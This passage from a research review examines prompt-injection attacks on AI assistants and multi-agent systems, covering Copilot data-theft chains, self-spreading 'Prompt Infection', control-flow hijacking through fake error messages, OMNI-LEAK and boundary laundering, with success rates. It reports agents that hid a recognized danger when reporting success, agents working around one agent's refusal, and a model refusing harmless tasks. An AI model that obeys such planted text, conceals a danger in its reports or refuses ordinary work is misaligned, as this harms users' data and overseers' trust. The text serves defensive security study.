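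Security engineers call this kind of forwarding server-side request forgery, and Varonis notes that they have known about it for more than a decade. The attacker normally needs a way to place an image on a page the victim is viewing. In SearchLeak, the misled model placed the image by writing its address, with the private data filled in, into its answer.

None of the seven chains in the table used a tool for sending messages. Microsoft had already recognized the risk from images and code, but its protections failed in four of the chains: EchoLeak, SearchLeak, and ReLeak's image and code chains. In CoSnitch and ShadowLeak, the agent used its ordinary web access. The saved-file chain is the most likely to have used a channel nobody had considered, because the request came from a background service that was not one of Copilot's tools.

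A firm reviewing its assistant therefore has to include every program that makes network requests in response to the assistant's output, such as the browser or the file store. Varonis recommends checking allowed domains for services that fetch addresses supplied by users. It also advises developers to clean the assistant's output as it is displayed, because the protection in SearchLeak was applied too late.

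### Whether the fixes closed a class of attack

Microsoft's fixes seem to have closed particular paths. Microsoft published CVE-2026-42824, the entry for SearchLeak, on June 4, 2026, and mitigated the flaw on its own servers. Within about eleven weeks, Cato had reported a zero-click attack that also sent data out through Bing. Antipov describes the two channels as similar, so Cato may not have used exactly the same Bing function, but Bing could still forward stolen data after Microsoft's response to SearchLeak.

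Before SearchLeak, Varonis had used a prompt in a link to steal data from Copilot Personal, in an attack it called Reprompt. According to a Cloud Security Alliance repost of the research, the attacker's server sent further instructions after the first prompt, so inspecting the link wouldn't reveal what the attacker wanted. Varonis reported Reprompt in August 2025 and Microsoft fixed it in January 2026. A prompt in a link then also worked on the company version of Copilot, despite its additional protections. Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, but it remained open in Copilot Personal until August 18, 2026.

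Cato concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. That is a fair criticism of the injection filter and the Bing channel. The other two ReLeak chains result partly from new features, because an assistant that can create files and run programs has more ways to leak data. A complete fix for EchoLeak's image channel wouldn't have stopped either of them. But none of the researchers reports that an original chain worked again after its fix.

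OpenAI's later rule, which allows only publicly known web addresses to load automatically, comes closer to blocking a whole class of attacks because it applies however the attacker words the injected instructions.

Among the Microsoft flaws with known dates, the code chain was fixed fastest. ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025) dates OpenAI's fix to early August, after a report on June 18. These times run from the researchers' report, so they don't show how long each flaw had existed. Because the providers run these assistants on their own servers, a fix reaches every customer without an update. Customers have few options before it arrives. Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented EchoLeak, so customers could only disconnect Copilot from the data or not use it.

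Severity scores are a poor guide to which of these flaws mattered most. The Next Web gives EchoLeak a score of 9.3 out of 10 and SearchLeak 6.5. A 6.5 counts as medium, but Microsoft also rated SearchLeak critical on its own scale. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) attributes the lower score to the required click and reports a 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. The Next Web, however, found 6.5 in that database, and Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-42824* (2026), a copy of Microsoft's entry, also lists 6.5. CoSnitch needed one click too but scored 8.8, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, perhaps partly because it could alter the assistant's memory.

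### Who found the flaws, and whether anyone used them

The researchers all worked for companies that sell security products, and in the EchoLeak report, Ravia recommends Aim Labs' own protection against scope violations. Such companies benefit from memorable names, claims to be first and alarming descriptions. But the flaws are well established, because Microsoft and OpenAI fixed them. The detailed accounts of EchoLeak, SearchLeak and CoSnitch describe demonstrations without giving success rates, so they show that the attacks could work but not how often they would.

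News coverage adds little independent confirmation. Several reports on ReLeak retell an article by the security news site BleepingComputer, and AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) labels the story credible but not yet independently confirmed. The named cases aren't a complete list. Microsoft's May 7 advisory, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), covers a separate flaw, CVE-2026-26129.

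No criminal is known to have used any of the Copilot flaws. According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that EchoLeak had affected no customers, and The Next Web reports that Microsoft found no evidence of malicious use of SearchLeak. Varonis saw no sign that anyone had exploited CoSnitch. Cato knew of no victims of ReLeak, and Microsoft's advisory on that flaw told customers they didn't need to do anything.

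Microsoft's statements are stronger evidence than those of the researchers, who can't search its customers' records. Varonis warned that CoSnitch's web requests looked the same as Copilot's normal ones, so Varonis's failure to see an attack is weak evidence that none took place. It is also unclear how thoroughly Microsoft searched, or how far back its records go.

Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026) outlines how an investigator could look for such a theft. The investigator would compare incoming external emails, Copilot's searches of mail and files, any image addresses in its answers, and the browser's requests to outside domains. They could reconstruct the leak by matching a suspicious email with an ordinary question from the user and an outgoing request. For the saved-file and code chains, the outgoing request would be in Microsoft's records, not the customer's.

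## How does an injection pass from the agent that reads to the agent that sends?

In the six-agent version of the wholesale firm's assistant, the inbox agent opens the supplier's price list but can't send mail. The mail agent can write to anyone but never sees the price list, and neither can open the customer database. The attack can still work because the agents send each other text. The firm might miss this if it applied the lethal trifecta test to each sub-agent separately, since none would seem able to leak the records on its own.

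### The permissions of the whole system

In a multi-agent system, the tools that supply the three parts of the trifecta can belong to different agents, so the set to check is everything the agents hold between them:

T = T_1 ∪ T_2 ∪ … ∪ T_n

where T_i is the set of tools that agent i holds. The firm's six agents hold the same five tools as the single agent did, so T stays the same and still supplies all three parts.

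When the tools are divided among agents, the attack also needs messages to carry the attacker's request from the inbox agent to the database agent, and then to carry the records to an agent that can send them. In the firm's assistant, all these messages go through the orchestrator. It has no mail or database tool, but it can get other agents to use theirs, so misleading it is almost as useful to the attacker as misleading a single agent with every tool.

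Chu notes that a compromised agent relays the attack through its normal outputs, and that sub-agents carry out an orchestrator's instructions without checking them independently. The attacker therefore doesn't need access to the messages between agents.

The inbox agent may drop the malicious request, because its job is to summarize, and a good summary of a price list would leave out a paragraph about customer records. Researchers have got around this by writing text that each agent copies into its message to the next, and by disguising the request as an error that the orchestrator has to deal with.

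### Prompt Infection

In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) described an injection that copies itself from agent to agent within a single system. Greshake and colleagues had already shown planted text spreading from one person's mailbox to another's.

The planted text contains instructions for an agent to abandon its original task and do a new one that depends on its role and tools. It also contains a shared note, where each agent can add data for the next, and an instruction to repeat the whole text in the agent's output. At the wholesale firm, the inbox agent would repeat the text to the orchestrator, the database agent would add the customer records to the note, and the mail agent would send the note to the attacker.

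Lee and Tiwari call the effect "recursive collapse". Normally N agents each perform a different function on the user's input x:

f_1 ∘ f_2 ∘ … ∘ f_N(x)

After infection, they all repeat the same one:

PromptInfection^(N)(x, data)

where "data" is the shared note.

The researchers tested this on a simulated assistant running on GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo, with 120 user instructions involving emails, PDFs and web pages. Stealing data required at least three compromised agents. One read the malicious document, another retrieved invented personal details from a spreadsheet, and a third wrote a program to send them to an outside server. For comparison, they also wrote a plain version of the attack that made the first agent pass on a command without copying the full text.

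When all the agents shared the complete message history, the self-copying version was better at stealing data from a system of three agents, but the plain version did better in larger systems, by an average of 8.48%. Lee and Tiwari attribute this to the extra work of copying the text, which gave each agent more chances to make a mistake. When agents saw only part of the history, one uninfected agent could stop the injection from spreading, and the success rate of the self-copying version fell by about 20%. The plain version rarely got past two agents, so it was of little use for thefts that required three.

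The self-copying attack succeeded over 80% of the time with GPT-4o, according to the summary in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025). GPT-4o was better than GPT-3.5 at ignoring the planted text, which accounted for 66% of the attack's failures with GPT-4o and 9% with GPT-3.5. But once infected, GPT-4o copied the text and carried out the steps more accurately than GPT-3.5.

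Lee and Tiwari put the sending agent's name in front of each message so that the recipient could tell it hadn't come from the user. This reduced the attacks' success rate by only 5%, perhaps because the label identifies the last agent to handle a request rather than the stranger who wrote it. Combining the labels with a special symbol that marked text from other agents stopped every attack in the test. The researchers wrote those attacks by hand and warn that automatically generated ones might get through.

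*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) counts Prompt Infection as one of two demonstrations that established AI worms as a category of attack. Both models tested are old, so its success rates are now mainly of historical interest. The method also leaves a long block of planted text in the agents' messages, where a person or a filter may notice it.

### Control-flow hijacking

Triedman and colleagues found a less conspicuous method. They distinguish data, the content an agent produces, such as a summary of the price list, from metadata. Metadata is information about how the work is going, such as a status report or an error message. The orchestrator uses metadata to decide which agent should act next, but it receives both as text, and language models don't reliably tell them apart.

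In the simplest version of the attack, a user asks to see a file's contents. The file agent opens the file and finds a fake permission error with the message that the file can be read only by running it as a program. The agent reports this to the orchestrator. Orchestrators are supposed to find ways around errors, so this one asks the code agent to run the file, which contains the attacker's program.

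The agents can all stay on the user's task, because running the file looks like the way to complete it. The file agent becomes a confused deputy because it presents the attacker's request as its own report. A malicious price list could similarly contain a fake import error that the firm can supposedly fix only by sending some records to the supplier.

Triedman and colleagues define the attack using an action trace, which is a list of what the agents do. They treat the system as a graph, MAS = (A, C), where A is the set of agents and C the set of connections between them. In simplified form, a trace looks like this:

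A_1^α → A_2^β → … → A_n^σ(d) → A_n^τ

Here A_i^α means that agent i performs action α, and σ(d) is an action on an outside document d, such as opening it. Each arrow is a control-flow step, in which the output of one action helps determine what happens next. If the attacker replaces d with a malicious document d′, the trace becomes:

A_1^α → … → A_n^σ(d′) → attack trace

The agent acts on the user's request until it opens d′, then follows the attacker's plan. At the wholesale firm, the attack trace would consist of a database lookup and an outgoing email. Strictly, the definition requires the diversion to last until the end of the trace, so it doesn't quite cover the theft described earlier, in which the assistant goes back to writing the manager's summary.

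### Experiments with AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT

The researchers tested three open-source frameworks for building multi-agent systems, mostly with their default settings. Of the orchestrators available in AutoGen, Magentic-One and Selector use a model to choose the next agent, while Round-Robin gives the agents turns in a fixed order. Magentic-One also keeps a record of the tasks.

In the main experiment, the user asked the system to look at a web page, which redirected it to a malicious file. An attack succeeded if the system ran a program that would give the attacker remote control of the computer. The researchers combined three styles of false error message with two wordings of the user's request and ran each combination ten times. They also tried three injection templates from earlier research.

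| Framework and orchestrator | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Reported average | Older injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% | 58% | 0% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% | 64% | No result |
| AutoGen, Round-Robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% | 58% | 1% |
| CrewAI | 62% | 43% | No result | No result | 53% | 0% |
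| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% | 45% | 0% |

The reported averages range from 45% to 64%, but some of them don't match the results for individual models. Plain averages of those results would range from about 49% to 77%. Either way, the attack often worked, and it worked even with Round-Robin, where no orchestrator chooses the next agent, probably because each agent could see part of what the others had done.

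The older injections almost never worked, and Triedman and colleagues conclude that control-flow hijacking is a different kind of attack from indirect prompt injection. Whether it is depends on the definition, since the attacker still plants text in content that an agent will read. Trail of Bits, a security firm that reproduced the attack, considers it a variant of prompt injection. The comparison shows that a system can resist familiar injections and still fail against a false error message. Choi and colleagues later found a similar gap between forged data and older command injections.

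Success also depended on the form of the malicious content. Attacks using a local file, such as a saved email attachment, succeeded in 67% to 77% of AutoGen runs and 58% of CrewAI runs, but only 3% of MetaGPT runs. When AutoGen visited a web page that contained both the false error and the program, attacks succeeded in only 19% to 22% of runs. A screenshot of the redirecting page worked in 27% to 36% of runs, even though the page had no text for a program to extract.

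Running an attacker's program can expose everything on a computer, but the researchers tested separately whether an attack could steal a particular record. They used CrewAI, the only one of the three frameworks that let them add a store of private data. The malicious content contained instructions for the system to compile a profile of the user, including details such as a social security number, then download a program and use it to send the profile to the attacker.

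| Orchestrator's model | Sub-agents' model | Theft through a local file | Theft through a web page |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 37% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | 65% | 18% |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | 23% | 18% |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | 42% | 3% |

These rates are mostly lower than those for just running a program, probably because the theft takes more steps. Thefts succeeded more often on average when the stronger model was the orchestrator, which suggests that good planning also helps the attacker. For the wholesale firm, this test is a better guide than the 45% to 64% figures because the system had to find private data before it could send any. But the system sent the data with a program, not a mail agent.

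### When an individual agent refuses

When a user directly asked GPT-4o to run the remote-control program, it never did, and it refused outright in 72% of cases. But systems built on GPT-4o ran the same kind of program in 58% to 90% of the web attacks.

The logs help explain why. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognized that the program was malicious and wrote warnings next to the code, but it reported success to the orchestrator without mentioning the danger. The orchestrator then told the coding agent to run the program. In an AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write the malicious program, so the file agent wrote one instead and added a comment that nobody should run it, and the code-running agent then ran it.

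In both cases, one agent recognized the danger, but that didn't cancel the task. Multi-agent systems are useful partly because they try another approach when one fails. Unless the developer has made refusals binding, the system can treat a refusal like any other failure. If the firm's mail agent refused to send the customer records, the orchestrator might have the code agent upload them instead.

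### Requests from another agent

An agent may also refuse a request in a document but accept the same request from another agent. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested 18 models with instructions to install malware. They gave the instructions directly, hid them in a document that the agent retrieved, or had one agent read the document and ask a second agent to run the command. Seventeen models ran the malware at least once after a direct request, and 15 did so after reading the document. All 18 did so when another agent made the request, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, which had not run the malware after reading the document.

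The 100% figure isn't a success rate per attempt. Lupinacci and colleagues tried six versions of the attack up to three times each and called a model vulnerable if any attempt worked. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 18 would be

1 − (1 − 0.10)^18 ≈ 85%

so even a fairly resistant model would usually count as vulnerable.

Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy. But the agent that received the command had only one job, to carry out what other agents sent it, and it received the command without the persuasive text that might have served as a warning. Both facts could account for some of the effect. The firm's mail agent would be in much the same position, because it would receive an ordinary-looking order to send a message, with no sign that the order originated in a price list.

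AppOmni, a security company, found this problem in Now Assist, the AI assistant in ServiceNow's business software. The software puts agents on the same team by default and lets them discover each other. Even with ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection switched on, a researcher got a seemingly harmless agent to recruit more powerful ones, which changed records and emailed the contents of other records to outside addresses. According to Cyber Security News, the malicious instructions can sit in data fields that other agents read.

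Aaron Costello, AppOmni's head of cloud software security research, told The Hacker News (2025) that this was expected behaviour under the default settings, not a bug in the AI. AppOmni sells a product for monitoring such agents and gives no success rate for the attack. Still, the attack is closer to the theft from the wholesale firm than any of the Copilot attacks are, because an agent sent the data out by email.

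### How the layout of the system affects the attack

Trail of Bits' *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* (July 2025) recreates control-flow hijacking on another framework, Google's Agent Development Kit. In the basic version, a user asks for a summary of a web page, and the page gets the web agent to pass a malicious program to the code agent. The demonstrations show that an attack can work but don't measure how often.

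Another demonstration spreads the lethal trifecta over three web pages and two agents. The web agent reads a malicious page and saves a false user preference in its memory. It then opens a page of medical records, which puts private data in its context. A third page contains an unfinished program. The web agent completes it with the medical data and passes the program to the code agent, which sends the data out. Because the attack is spread over three visits, a check on any single page might find nothing worth blocking.

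The engineers also warn about loops. In one demonstration, the code agent can create web pages, and the web agent can read them and call the code agent again. One malicious page therefore leads to a second, which leaves a lasting instruction in the web agent's memory. The wholesale firm's assistant has a similar loop, because the mail agent can write to an address that the inbox agent reads. A planted request could come back the next morning in a message from the firm itself.

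A security check can also miss an injection because it is in the wrong place. In another demonstration, the web agent uses a model to screen text from the web, but the attacker puts the instruction in the web address that the user pastes in, which the check never examines. Trail of Bits recommends building checks into the software that connects the agents, since an attacker can manipulate an agent into reporting that a check has passed.

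Knowing which agents can message each other isn't enough to predict how well a system will resist an injection. *ACIArena* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested one attack on systems with the same connections but different agent roles, and it succeeded almost every time in some and largely failed in others. The full benchmark has 1,356 test cases for six systems, including AutoGen and MetaGPT. It assumes a stronger attacker than the supplier, one who can sometimes rewrite an agent's standing instructions or tamper with messages in transit, and it uses GPT-4o and other models from that period.

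### Newer models and frameworks

The 2025 percentages are too old to use as estimates for current products, but the mechanism still works. The best evidence is in *From Monoliths to Swarms*, in which Malla and Siby (2026) gave the same web tasks and tools to a single CrewAI agent and to a team of seven agents.

In one test, the user asked the agents to buy a product and, if anything went wrong, to look online for a fix and apply it. The checkout page always showed an error. The attacker had planted a forum post with a false fix, which was to save the user's login session details in a file and upload it to a checking service that the attacker ran. The attack counted as a success if the live session details reached the attacker.

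| Model | Single agent | Team of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58% | 67% |

Three of the four models leaked more often as a team than alone. Malla and Siby attribute this partly to lost context. The file agent downloaded the session details and reported back. When it later received a separate request to upload the file, it no longer had the information that the file was sensitive. The fourth model, GPT-5.2, leaked less often as a team. In most of the failed attacks on the two GPT teams, an agent had wrongly concluded that it lacked a tool it needed, so GPT-5.2's lower rate was not the result of its team noticing the attack.

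A second test used a fake Amazon login page. GPT-5.4 gave away the user's password in 11% of runs as a single agent and 69% as a team. The other three models did so in at least 92% of runs in either arrangement.

Each of these rates combines 36 runs across three setups: ordinary instructions, instructions with added security warnings, and a planning step before the agents acted. The warnings reduced session theft to zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 both alone and in a team, but for Claude Sonnet 4.5 only when it worked alone. The planning step didn't reliably help, and the GPT-5.2 team's rate rose from 33% to 75% with it. The user had told the agents to apply fixes from the web, which made the attack easier. Unlike the agents at the wholesale firm, these agents could delegate to one another directly, so the rates may not apply to a system with a central orchestrator.

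False metadata also misleads newer single-agent products. Choi and colleagues planted the identifier of a page's "Buy Now" button so that Claude in Chrome mistook it for a "Read More" button and clicked it. They also misled Claude Code with a forged record of a tool call.

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) tested a six-agent system for analysing financial documents on three older models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3. Injections in tool results made an agent act outside its role in 43% of attempts, and injections in messages between agents did so in 31%. These figures use the highest rate among the three models for each type of attack, and acting outside a role doesn't necessarily leak data.

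Paul and Nandy also had agents sign their messages and attach a record of who had contributed to them, and the success rate of attacks between agents fell to 2.8%. A signature alone can't be enough, because a misled inbox agent would sign the attacker's request as its own. The record would have to show that the request came from the price list, and the receiving agent would have to act on that information.

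Some agents refuse to pass malicious text on. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a tester who wasn't the agent's owner tried to get it to publish a disguised injection for other agents to read. The tester used encoded text, an image and fake system settings, but the agent refused more than 14 variations. This is encouraging evidence that agents can resist obvious attempts to spread an injection, but here the agent had a suspicious request to recognize. When the injection is a false error message, the agent that reads it can pass it on just by reporting what looks like an ordinary problem.

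## Does dividing the work and restricting access protect the data?

A company can restrict its assistant to data that the person using it is allowed to see. If warehouse staff at the wholesale firm aren't allowed to see contracts, the database agent can't open one while a warehouse worker is logged in. Naik and colleagues designed OMNI-LEAK to test whether this safeguard still works when one injection can mislead several agents.

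### An injection that waits for a privileged user

Their test system has an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, which sends email. The database has a public table about employees and a private one that includes their social security numbers. When the user lacks the necessary privileges, the database agent can't read the private table or even find out that it exists. The attacker doesn't have those privileges, so typing a malicious request into the system would achieve nothing. The attack depends on a privileged user:

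1. The attacker gets an injection into a record in the public table. Naik and colleagues leave the method open, but suggest a junior employee who can add records, or a customer whose complaint the company's software files automatically.
2. A privileged user asks a harmless question, such as which department a colleague works in. The database agent retrieves the planted record, and the injection enters its context.
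3. The database agent follows the injection and reads the private table, which it can now do because of who is asking.
4. It returns the social security numbers to the orchestrator, with an instruction to send them to the attacker's address.
5. The orchestrator passes this on to the notification agent, which sends the email.

Every access check passes because the user is allowed to read the private table. The software doesn't check whether answering a question about someone's department requires social security numbers.

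Dividing the work doesn't stop the attack either. The database agent isn't told that the notification agent exists, but it only has to pass the request to the orchestrator.

### How many queries a theft took

Naik and colleagues wrote ten injections. Some presented the theft as a step that had to come before the user's request, some were worded as a company audit rule, some required a fixed output format that included the private data, and one combined all three. Each had one version for an attacker who knows how the private table is organized and another for an attacker who doesn't. The researchers tested every version with each of five harmless questions and three database sizes, from 5 to 100 rows per table, and repeated each combination ten times, for a total of 3,000 runs per model.

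A run counted as a success only if the correct numbers reached the attacker's address. If an agent sent them to the wrong address, the run counted as a failure, even though the data had left the company. The researchers report the expected number of queries per successful attack:

E = ⌈runs / successful runs⌉

Each figure below comes from 500 runs, and the three figures in a cell are for the small, medium and large databases.

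| Model | Attacker knows the table's structure | Attacker doesn't know it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6, 4, 6 | 7, 7, 9 or 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17, 17, 9 | 18, 20, 14 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23, 17, 18 | 42, 34, 56 |
| o4-mini | 500, none, none | No successes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No successes | No successes |

The paper gives both 9 and 13 for GPT-4.1 mini with the large database. Naik and colleagues conclude that hiding the table's structure adds little protection. That is true for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but GPT-4.1 needed roughly two to three times as many queries when the attacker didn't know the structure. Database size had no consistent effect on the success rate, but a single success with the large database leaked 100 social security numbers instead of five.

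The injections also disrupted ordinary work. GPT-4.1 answered 92% to 100% of the harmless questions correctly without an injection and 62% to 78% with one. An employee might notice the wrong answers but would probably not suspect a theft.

### A weak reader under a strong orchestrator

A company might try to save money by using a strong model as the orchestrator and cheaper ones as sub-agents. Naik and colleagues tested this with their most and least resistant models. When Claude Sonnet 4 was the orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini ran the sub-agents, an attack succeeded once every 6 to 16 queries. A system built entirely on GPT-4.1 mini leaked about as often, once every 4 to 13 queries, so the stronger orchestrator gave little or no protection. With the roles reversed, attacks succeeded once every 84 queries in one setup, once every 250 in another, and never in the rest.

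The researchers attribute this to paraphrasing. GPT-4.1 mini reworded the injection when it reported to the orchestrator, and the new wording hid the attacker's intent. Claude Sonnet 4 could recognize the original text as suspicious but never received it. The test changed both sub-agents at once, so the weaker notification agent may also have contributed.

Newer products show a similar weakness. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) tested the programming agents Claude Code and Codex on questions about fictional facts. The answers were in a collection of files that also contained forged records. A careful reader could spot a forgery because it was older than the record it supposedly corrected and lacked the reference line that every genuine record had. The orchestrators were Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the weaker sub-agents were Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra.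 The table shows how many of 180 questions the system got wrong because of the forgery.

| Product and forgery | Strong model reads the files | Weak model reads them, no orchestrator | Strong model delegates to the weak one | Strong model delegates to an equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, false expert note | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, five forged documents | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, false expert note | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |

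Delegation did almost no harm when the sub-agent was as strong as the orchestrator. Wang and Mannby conclude that a system is about as safe as its weakest agent. That fits the results for the false expert note, but with the five forged documents the strong orchestrator still prevented nearly half of the weak model's errors. The results also apply only to the agent that reads the files, and a weak model in another role might do less harm.

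The reports that Claude Code's sub-agents sent back help explain the errors. When Opus 5 read the five forged documents itself, it noticed the missing reference line in all 180 runs. Haiku 4.5 mentioned the missing line in only 96 of its 180 reports. The system then gave the wrong answer in 21 of those 96 cases (22%) and in 54 of the other 84 (64%). However, leaving out the warning made no clear difference with the false expert note, so lost warnings are probably only part of the explanation.

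Nobody stole data in this experiment, and the models resisted explicit injected commands wherever Wang and Mannby tried them, so we can't use the results to estimate how often a current system would email out private records. But the results support the paraphrasing explanation, and control-flow hijacking also relies on an agent reporting false information as fact. The wholesale firm might choose a cheap model for its inbox agent, which reads the most text, but that agent also has the best chance of recognizing an attack.

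### Different goals and more agents

Naik and colleagues also tested two smaller systems, one with only the database agent and one with an orchestrator as well. Neither could send email, so the researchers changed the attacker's goal to copying the private data into the public table. Because the goals differed, comparing these results with the main experiment doesn't show whether a single agent is safer than several.

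Claude Sonnet 4 never emailed the data in 3,000 runs, but it did sometimes copy the data when that was the injection's goal. When the injection described the table's structure, the model copied the data once every 9 to 15 queries. Without that description, the database agent working alone never copied the data, while the system with an orchestrator did so once every 78 to 500 queries.

In the logs, the same database agent reacted differently to almost identical text. In one emailing test, it called the planted record malicious and ignored it. In a copying test, it treated the record as an obstacle and looked for a simpler query. Naik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may have trained the model to recognize phishing, which often involves a suspicious email address, but they didn't test this. A company that checked only for emailed leaks would have overestimated how safe this model was.

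To test the effect of system size more fairly, the researchers kept the emailing goal and added two agents, one for reports and one for calendars. The extra agents had no consistent effect. When the attacker didn't know the table's structure, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash took 33 to 46 queries per success instead of 14 to 20. Attacks on GPT-4.1 took more queries with the small database and fewer with the other two, and the number for GPT-4.1 mini changed little.

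### Newer models and separately protected agents

OMNI-LEAK tested models from 2025 and used the same ten injections throughout, whereas a real attacker can revise a text that fails. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran, participants could revise their attacks, and they beat all 13 models at least some of the time. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models also worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time, so an attacker could develop a text against a resistant model and reuse it on others.

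*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models by dividing the tools in the AgentDojo benchmark among an orchestrator and several sub-agents. Without added defences, attacks succeeded in 36.1% of 949 test cases with GPT-4.1 and 24.6% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1.5% with Claude Fable 5 and none with GPT-5.5. These were also fixed attacks, and not all were attempts to steal data. Claude Fable 5's low rate may partly reflect general caution, since it refused 52 of the benchmark's 97 harmless tasks even without an injection.

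Peters-Gill and colleagues also recreated the OMNI-LEAK system with GPT-5.2 and protected each agent with CaMeL, a design in which the model that plans an agent's actions never sees what its tools return. All five attacks failed. Five attempts are too few to rule out an occasional success, but the design gives good reason to expect such attacks to fail, because a planted record can't make the database agent add a query for private data.

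Another attack got through the same protection. A user asked the system to send Julie a Slack message summarizing all job applicants, and the database contained an injection. The database agent and the orchestrator both followed their plans, but the summary that the orchestrator passed to the notification agent in a message contained the injection. The notification agent treats such messages as instructions from its user, so it sent Julie the summary and also emailed it to the attacker.

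Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. Each agent treated text from its own tools as untrusted, but the text lost that status when it passed to another agent. The attacker also had less to do than in OMNI-LEAK, because the user had already asked the agents to retrieve the private data and send it to someone.

### From a success rate to a risk of exposure

An injection in a database stays there until someone removes it, so it gets another chance with every query that retrieves it. If each query has the same independent probability p of causing a leak, the chance of at least one leak in n queries is

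P(leak) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Success rate per query | 25 queries | 100 queries | 500 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.5% | 9.5% | 39.4% |
| 1 in 500 | 4.9% | 18.1% | 63.2% |
| 1 in 50 | 39.7% | 86.7% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 6 | 99.0% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Naik and colleagues warn that at a rate of 1 in 500, a company of 100 people could leak sensitive data within five days. They don't state how often employees use the system, but the figure fits one query per person per day, which makes 500 queries in five days. With that usage, the probability of a leak is about 63% within five days and reaches 95% after about 15 days.

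The example also assumes that every employee may read the private table and that every query retrieves the planted record. If only five of the 100 may read the table, and each makes one query a day that retrieves both the private data and the planted record, the system handles 25 dangerous queries in five days and the chance of a leak falls to 4.9%. Restricting access therefore protects the data by reducing the number of queries that can set off the theft. But if those five people each made 20 such queries a day, the risk would return to 63%.

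The success rate is uncertain. Only o4-mini had an emailing rate of 1 in 500, and that result rests on a single success, so the true rate for those attacks could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. The 3,000 failed attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 are stronger evidence, but they are still compatible with a success rate of up to about 1 in 1,000 at the usual 95% confidence level. Neither range covers injections that the researchers didn't try.

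Averaging over different injections can also misstate the risk. Against GPT-4.1, the injections that demanded a fixed output format almost never worked, while the combined one worked once every 9 to 25 queries. Suppose one of ten injections succeeds on 2% of queries and the other nine never do. The average success rate is 1 in 500, but an attacker who plants one at random has only about a 10% chance of a leak in 500 queries. An attacker who knows which one works is almost certain to get a leak in that many queries. So is an attacker who can plant all ten in separate records, as long as users' queries retrieve the working one often enough.

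### How much the agents tell each other

Dividing the work should also mean that each agent sees only the data it needs. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested whether agents limit what they share. Its 1,000 scenarios covered healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical scenario had 29 pieces of sensitive information, and the task required three of them. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did each task once as a single agent and once as two agents, with a coordinator delegating to a worker. Excluding incomplete runs left 4,979 pairs of results.

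The researchers counted a leak whenever information that the task didn't require appeared in a channel, even if it only passed between two agents in the same system. They identified seven channels and measured three of them in every run with two agents.

| Channel | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| Final output to the user | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | 46.7% |
| Data sent to tools | 62% to 86%, depending on the model, in a smaller test |
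| System logs | Higher than for data sent to tools, in the same smaller test |
| Data returned by tools | Only a demonstration |
| Saved files | Only a demonstration |

The single agents leaked data in 43.2% of their final outputs, so dividing the work was associated with fewer leaks there. El Yagoubi and colleagues caution that the two-agent version also gave the coordinator a more structured task, which may account for some of the improvement. The unnecessary data often moved into the messages between agents instead. Even Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which shared the least, leaked through these messages in 28.1% of its runs and through the final output in 3.3%.

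In 41.7% of all runs, the final output was clean but the messages or shared memory contained a leak. Since 68.9% of runs had a leak in the final output, messages or shared memory, checking the final output alone would miss about 61% of the runs with a leak. The paper describes the 41.7% as the share of violations that such a check would miss, but it is a share of all runs.

Half of the scenarios behind the 68.8% figure had no attacker, so it is not an attack success rate. Messages between agents leaked data in 69.3% of runs without an attacker, 70.6% when an attacker controlled outside content, as the supplier does in the wholesale example, and 66.3% when the attacker had compromised part of the system. The attacks therefore made almost no difference to how often this channel leaked. El Yagoubi and colleagues also report an attack success rate of 79.9%, but they counted an attack as successful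 whenever sensitive data appeared in any channel, which usually happened without an attack too.

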